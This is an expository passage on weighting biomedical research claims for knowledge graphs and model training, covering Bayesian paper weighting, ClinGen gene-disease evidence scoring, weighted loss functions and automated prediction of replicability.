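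Rzhetsky and Evans later worked with Alexander Belikov on a model that uses such clues to weight individual papers. Amaral, in *A cautionary tale from the machine scientist*, a commentary published in the same issue of a journal in 2022, describes it as an automated scientist that reads papers and updates what is known. The model deals with claims that one gene raises or lowers the activity of another. It has four steps:

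1. Text-mining software collects the claims, and the researchers match them to L1000 experiments in which cells overproduced one gene while robots measured the others. They use only claims from abstracts, because the rest of an article often repeats other people's findings.
2. A first model predicts whether the two genes affect each other at all, from their position in the network of published claims.
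3. A second model estimates the probability that each paper has the direction right. It learns from the L1000 results which features go with correct claims. The estimate rises if researchers have published many related claims about nearby genes, or have studied the interaction for many years. It falls if one group did most of the work, or if the papers share authors, institutions and citations.
4. Bayes' rule combines the papers, starting from even odds that the effect is an increase or a decrease.

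If p is the estimated probability that a paper is right, a paper reporting an increase multiplies the odds of an increase by p/(1 − p). A paper reporting a decrease multiplies them by (1 − p)/p.

Suppose three papers from one close-knit group report that gene A raises the activity of gene B, and the model gives each a 55% chance of being right. An independent paper reports a decrease, and the model gives it an 80% chance of being right. The odds of an increase are (0.55/0.45)³ × (0.2/0.8), or about 0.46, which is a probability of 31%. A simple count would favour an increase by three papers to one.

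The weights reduce the effect of dependent papers but don't remove it, because step 4 still multiplies them together as if they were independent. Thirty papers with a 55% chance each would give a probability of more than 99%, even if they all came from one laboratory. Belikov's formula has no equivalent of INDRA's systematic error rate, which limits how high the probability can rise as papers accumulate.

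Belikov's team tested the model on claims from two text-mined collections, GeneWays and Literome, using interactions left out of training. The table shows the AUROC for each task, where 0.5 is random guessing.

| Question | GeneWays | Literome |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two genes affect each other? | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Does this paper have the direction right? | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Is the effect an increase or a decrease, judging from all the papers? | 0.67 | 0.63 |

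The model was fairly good at judging a paper once it was clear that an effect existed. It did barely better than guessing when it had to tell whether an effect existed, which matters more for a fabricated paper about two unrelated genes. The third result is better than chance, but it doesn't show how much the weights contribute, because a plain count of papers would also beat chance.

Errors in extracting claims from papers also complicate the results. In earlier evaluations, 95% of GeneWays' claims matched the text, but only 25% of Literome's did. The researchers dropped one interaction from their final Literome models because an expert had judged all 150 extracted claims about it wrong or ambiguous.

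Neither the journal's reputation nor that of the authors' institution improved the predictions. Danchev and colleagues had found that claims from prominent journals were more likely to replicate, but those journals supplied only a tiny fraction of the claims. Both results suggest that weighting papers by prestige would do little to improve a database. They also suggest that a filter such as Pub-Guard-LLM, which depends heavily on reputation, is less suitable for finding false claims than for predicting retractions.

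Amaral thinks the main lesson may be about how science is organised, more than about helping scientists keep up with the literature. He worries that funding and influence are going to a few famous researchers, and suggests limiting how much money one person can control and how many manuscripts a person can submit each year. These proposals go well beyond the evidence. Belikov's team say their data can't support strong causal claims about reforming science, because they only observed which claims replicated. Using overlap between authors to weight claims in a database requires less evidence, because the overlap only has to predict which claims are unreliable, whatever the cause.

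### Keeping evidence on both sides

Other researchers have tried to represent conflicting papers without first deciding which one is right. *From Evidence to Knowledge* criticises knowledge graphs for treating extracted statements as certain facts. Its model assumes that biological relations have a hidden structure with several layers, and that each article gives a partial, noisy view of it. The model infers this structure from many articles. On a collection of biomedical papers, it produced stable groups that made biological sense. That is encouraging for random errors, but stability is a weaker test than a new experiment, because a hundred papers written from one template might also form a stable group.

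*Large Knowledge Model* (2026) describes a system that sorts evidence instead of calculating a probability. For each question, it retrieves claims and separates those that support an answer from those that oppose it. It has other categories for evidence that is insufficient, holds only under certain conditions, or comes from a different method. Each item stays linked to its source and experimental setting.

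Such categories would suit drug-gene claims well, since most of the effects in L1000 were inconsistent across conditions. A scientist could see that a drug raises a gene's activity in one type of cell and lowers it in another. But anyone training a model on this evidence still has to decide how much weight to give each item.

### Limiting what weak evidence can add

ClinGen, a US-funded consortium, gives different kinds of evidence different maximum scores when it assesses whether a fault in a single gene causes a disease. *Generating Clinical-Grade Gene–Disease Validity Classifications Through the ClinGen Data Platforms* (Wright, Thaxton and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring. Curators can give up to 12 points for genetic evidence from patients and families, and up to 6 for laboratory experiments. Limits also apply within each category. In one example, a limit reduced the score for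 experiments on the gene's function from 3 points to 2.

Evidence that scores up to 6 points is classed as "limited", 7 to 11 as "moderate" and 12 to 18 as "strong". Strong evidence becomes "definitive" if at least two publications have provided convincing support over three years or more. An expert panel then reviews the classification and can raise or lower it, or call the link disputed or refuted if there is evidence against it. Laboratory experiments alone cannot raise a gene above "limited", however many papers report them. Wright and colleagues note that without these limits, a large amount of weak evidence could raise a gene's classification too far.

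Hosseini, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Reappraisal of Reported Genes for Sudden Arrhythmic Death*, applied the system to Brugada syndrome, an inherited heart rhythm disorder that can kill without warning. Three teams separately reviewed 21 genes that laboratories were already testing in patients, reading 130 publications in 318.5 hours. All three rated the evidence as definitive for one gene, SCN5A, and limited for the other 20. A panel of nine experts then voted unanimously to label those 20 disputed.

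Researchers had proposed 19 of the 20 genes because they seemed biologically plausible, as psychiatrists had done with the depression genes. In many cases, they had found a rare variant of the gene in a few patients and assumed that it caused the disease. Larger databases later showed that many people carry rare, harmless variants. Hosseini and colleagues cite a check of about 4,000 people in which 1 in 23 carried a variant reported to cause Brugada syndrome, which affects about 1 person in 2,000.

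Related groups then reviewed three other disorders. *An International, Multicentered, Evidence-Based Reappraisal of Genes* (Adler, Novelli and colleagues, 2020) examined long QT syndrome, in which the heart takes too long to recharge between beats. *Evaluation of gene validity for CPVT and short QT syndrome* (Walsh, Adler and colleagues, 2021) covered short QT syndrome, in which the heart recharges too fast, and CPVT, in which exercise or strong emotion sets off a dangerous rhythm.

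| Disorder | Genes reviewed | Moderate evidence or better | Limited | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brugada syndrome | 21 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Long QT syndrome | 17 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| CPVT | 11 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Short QT syndrome | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The panels disputed 35 of the 58 links, or 60%, but that doesn't mean 60% of all recorded gene-disease links are doubtful. *The ClinGen Syndromic Disorders Gene Curation Expert Panel* reports that another panel reviewed 111 links for rare disorders affecting several parts of the body and found definitive evidence for 78 and limited evidence for only nine.

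A disputed link can also be partly right. For three of the four disputed CPVT genes, Walsh and colleagues concluded that the variants probably caused the patients' heart problems, but that the patients had a disorder other than CPVT. Deleting these three links from a knowledge graph without adding the correct ones would remove real information about the heart.

ClinGen's method could still miss fabrication. In the long QT review, Adler and colleagues assumed that the original papers had diagnosed their patients accurately, so invented patients would have earned points like real ones. Requiring repeated support over several years gives some protection. ClinGen also reassesses its less certain classifications after a set time, so a weight based on them can change as evidence accumulates.

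The greater problem is the amount of work. By January 2024, ClinGen had published 2,480 classifications, while Open Targets had 3.6 million associations in the 2025 release mentioned earlier. At the Brugada teams' pace of about 15 hours per gene, reviewing all the Open Targets associations would take some 54 million hours. ClinGen also covers only diseases caused by a single gene, so it would not review most claims about genes in stomach cancer.

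Drug developers have their own reason to give genetic evidence extra weight, because Buniello and colleagues mention that the odds of approval double when a disease's cause is understood, and human genetics is one of the main ways to find that cause. It helps because a disease can't change the variants a person inherited, though it can change the activity of thousands of genes. But "genetic" is too broad a label to base a weight on by itself, since the studies of SLC6A4 in depression and of the 20 Brugada genes were also genetic. ClinGen gives more points to a variant inherited along with a disease in a large family than to one found in a few unrelated patients.

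### Using the weights in training

A training program can use these weights by making mistakes on doubtful data cost less. For a model that predicts how strongly drugs act on proteins, the quantity to reduce becomes:

Total error = Σᵢ wᵢ × (predicted valueᵢ − recorded valueᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is the weight of measurement i, from 0 (ignore) to 1 (trust fully). At a weight of 0.2, a mistake in units that shifts a value by three log units would add only 1.8 to the total instead of 9, so training would pull the model much less toward the wrong value.

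The invented molecule with three known relatives shows the effect on a prediction. Suppose that someone suspects a unit error in the closest relative, P, and cuts its weight to a fifth:

| Treatment of P | Prediction if P's value is wrong | Prediction if P's value is right |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 1,600 nanomolar | 72 nanomolar |
| One fifth of the weight | 240 nanomolar | 89 nanomolar |
| Deleted | 98 nanomolar | 98 nanomolar |

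A team looking for molecules that work below 1,000 nanomolar would now keep this one. Deleting P would have worked better if its value was wrong, and slightly worse if it was right. Lowering its weight is a compromise for someone who doesn't know whether the value is right.

If P were the only known relative, its weight would make no difference, because an average of one value is that value. This limits how much weights can help with claims that rest on one paper, which made up 89% of Danchev's sample. A link-prediction model is less affected, because a drug's other links also shape its vector, and they matter more if the doubtful link has a low weight.

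Mervin and colleagues used a related method to predict drug activity, training the model on each compound's probability of being active instead of a yes-or-no label. This improved its predictions for compounds close to the cut-off. The method allows for random noise but would do little about fabricated data, since someone can invent a value as far above the cut-off as they like.

The BioKDN model learns its weights from the knowledge graph itself, so it could give a high weight to a false claim that fits the rest of the graph. Weights based on information outside the graph, such as ClinGen's classifications or the overlap between authors, would avoid this problem. Wright and colleagues suggest that ClinGen's data could be especially useful for training models on knowledge graphs, though they don't report testing this.

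### Predicting which findings will hold up

Ideally, software would read any paper and estimate the chance that its findings are true. The largest attempt to build such software was SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It covered economics, psychology and other social and behavioural sciences. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), researchers retested findings from 164 papers, and 49% of the papers replicated. Two groups of people who forecast the results were right 76% and 78% of the time.

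Three automated systems did much worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that they failed to tell replicable claims from non-replicable ones. One simulated a betting market in which software agents traded on the outcome. The others used features of the papers, knowledge graphs or the structure of the arguments. The teams had designed the systems to predict what human experts would say about each claim, partly because there were few replication results to learn from. The systems' scores modestly resembled the experts', so they seem to have picked up the general pattern of human opinion but not what made it accurate.

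SCORE also found that different signs of a paper's credibility were only weakly related. For example, a paper's result may hold when somebody reruns its analysis but not when somebody collects new data. A database that weighted papers by only one of these signs would therefore miss many unreliable papers.

Newer systems have done better. In 2025, the Center for Open Science began a three-round public competition in which teams submitted the probability that each claim would replicate. It scored them by the average squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a system that always answers 50% gets 0.25. The table uses figures from the center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge round 3 results*, which compares the claims that the teams rated highest and lowest.

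| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Top-rated fifth that replicated | Bottom-rated fifth that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The second round's results are less of a breakthrough than they appear, because its claims came from SCORE, as did those in the first round, and the teams could train on the first round's results. The third round used studies of health behaviour, and almost half of the teams did worse than they would have by answering 50% for every claim. They may have expected too many successes, because the replication rate was 46%, compared with 52% and 55% in the earlier rounds. The figures also somewhat overstate the teams' performance, since they include only each team's best-scoring model. The organisers said in the Center for Open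 Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge round 2 results* that models would have to score below 0.20 consistently to be a practical way to evaluate research.

Even so, the top-rated claims in the third round were twice as likely to replicate as the bottom-rated ones. That would justify giving the bottom-rated claims less weight, but deleting them would have removed the 29% of them that replicated.

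These systems may not work on laboratory biology, because their performance changed so much between two neighbouring fields. Developers would need many biological findings with known outcomes to train and test them. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology completed only 50 experiments, which is too few. L1000 provides tens of thousands of comparisons, but a system trained on them would also learn to predict L1000's mistakes.
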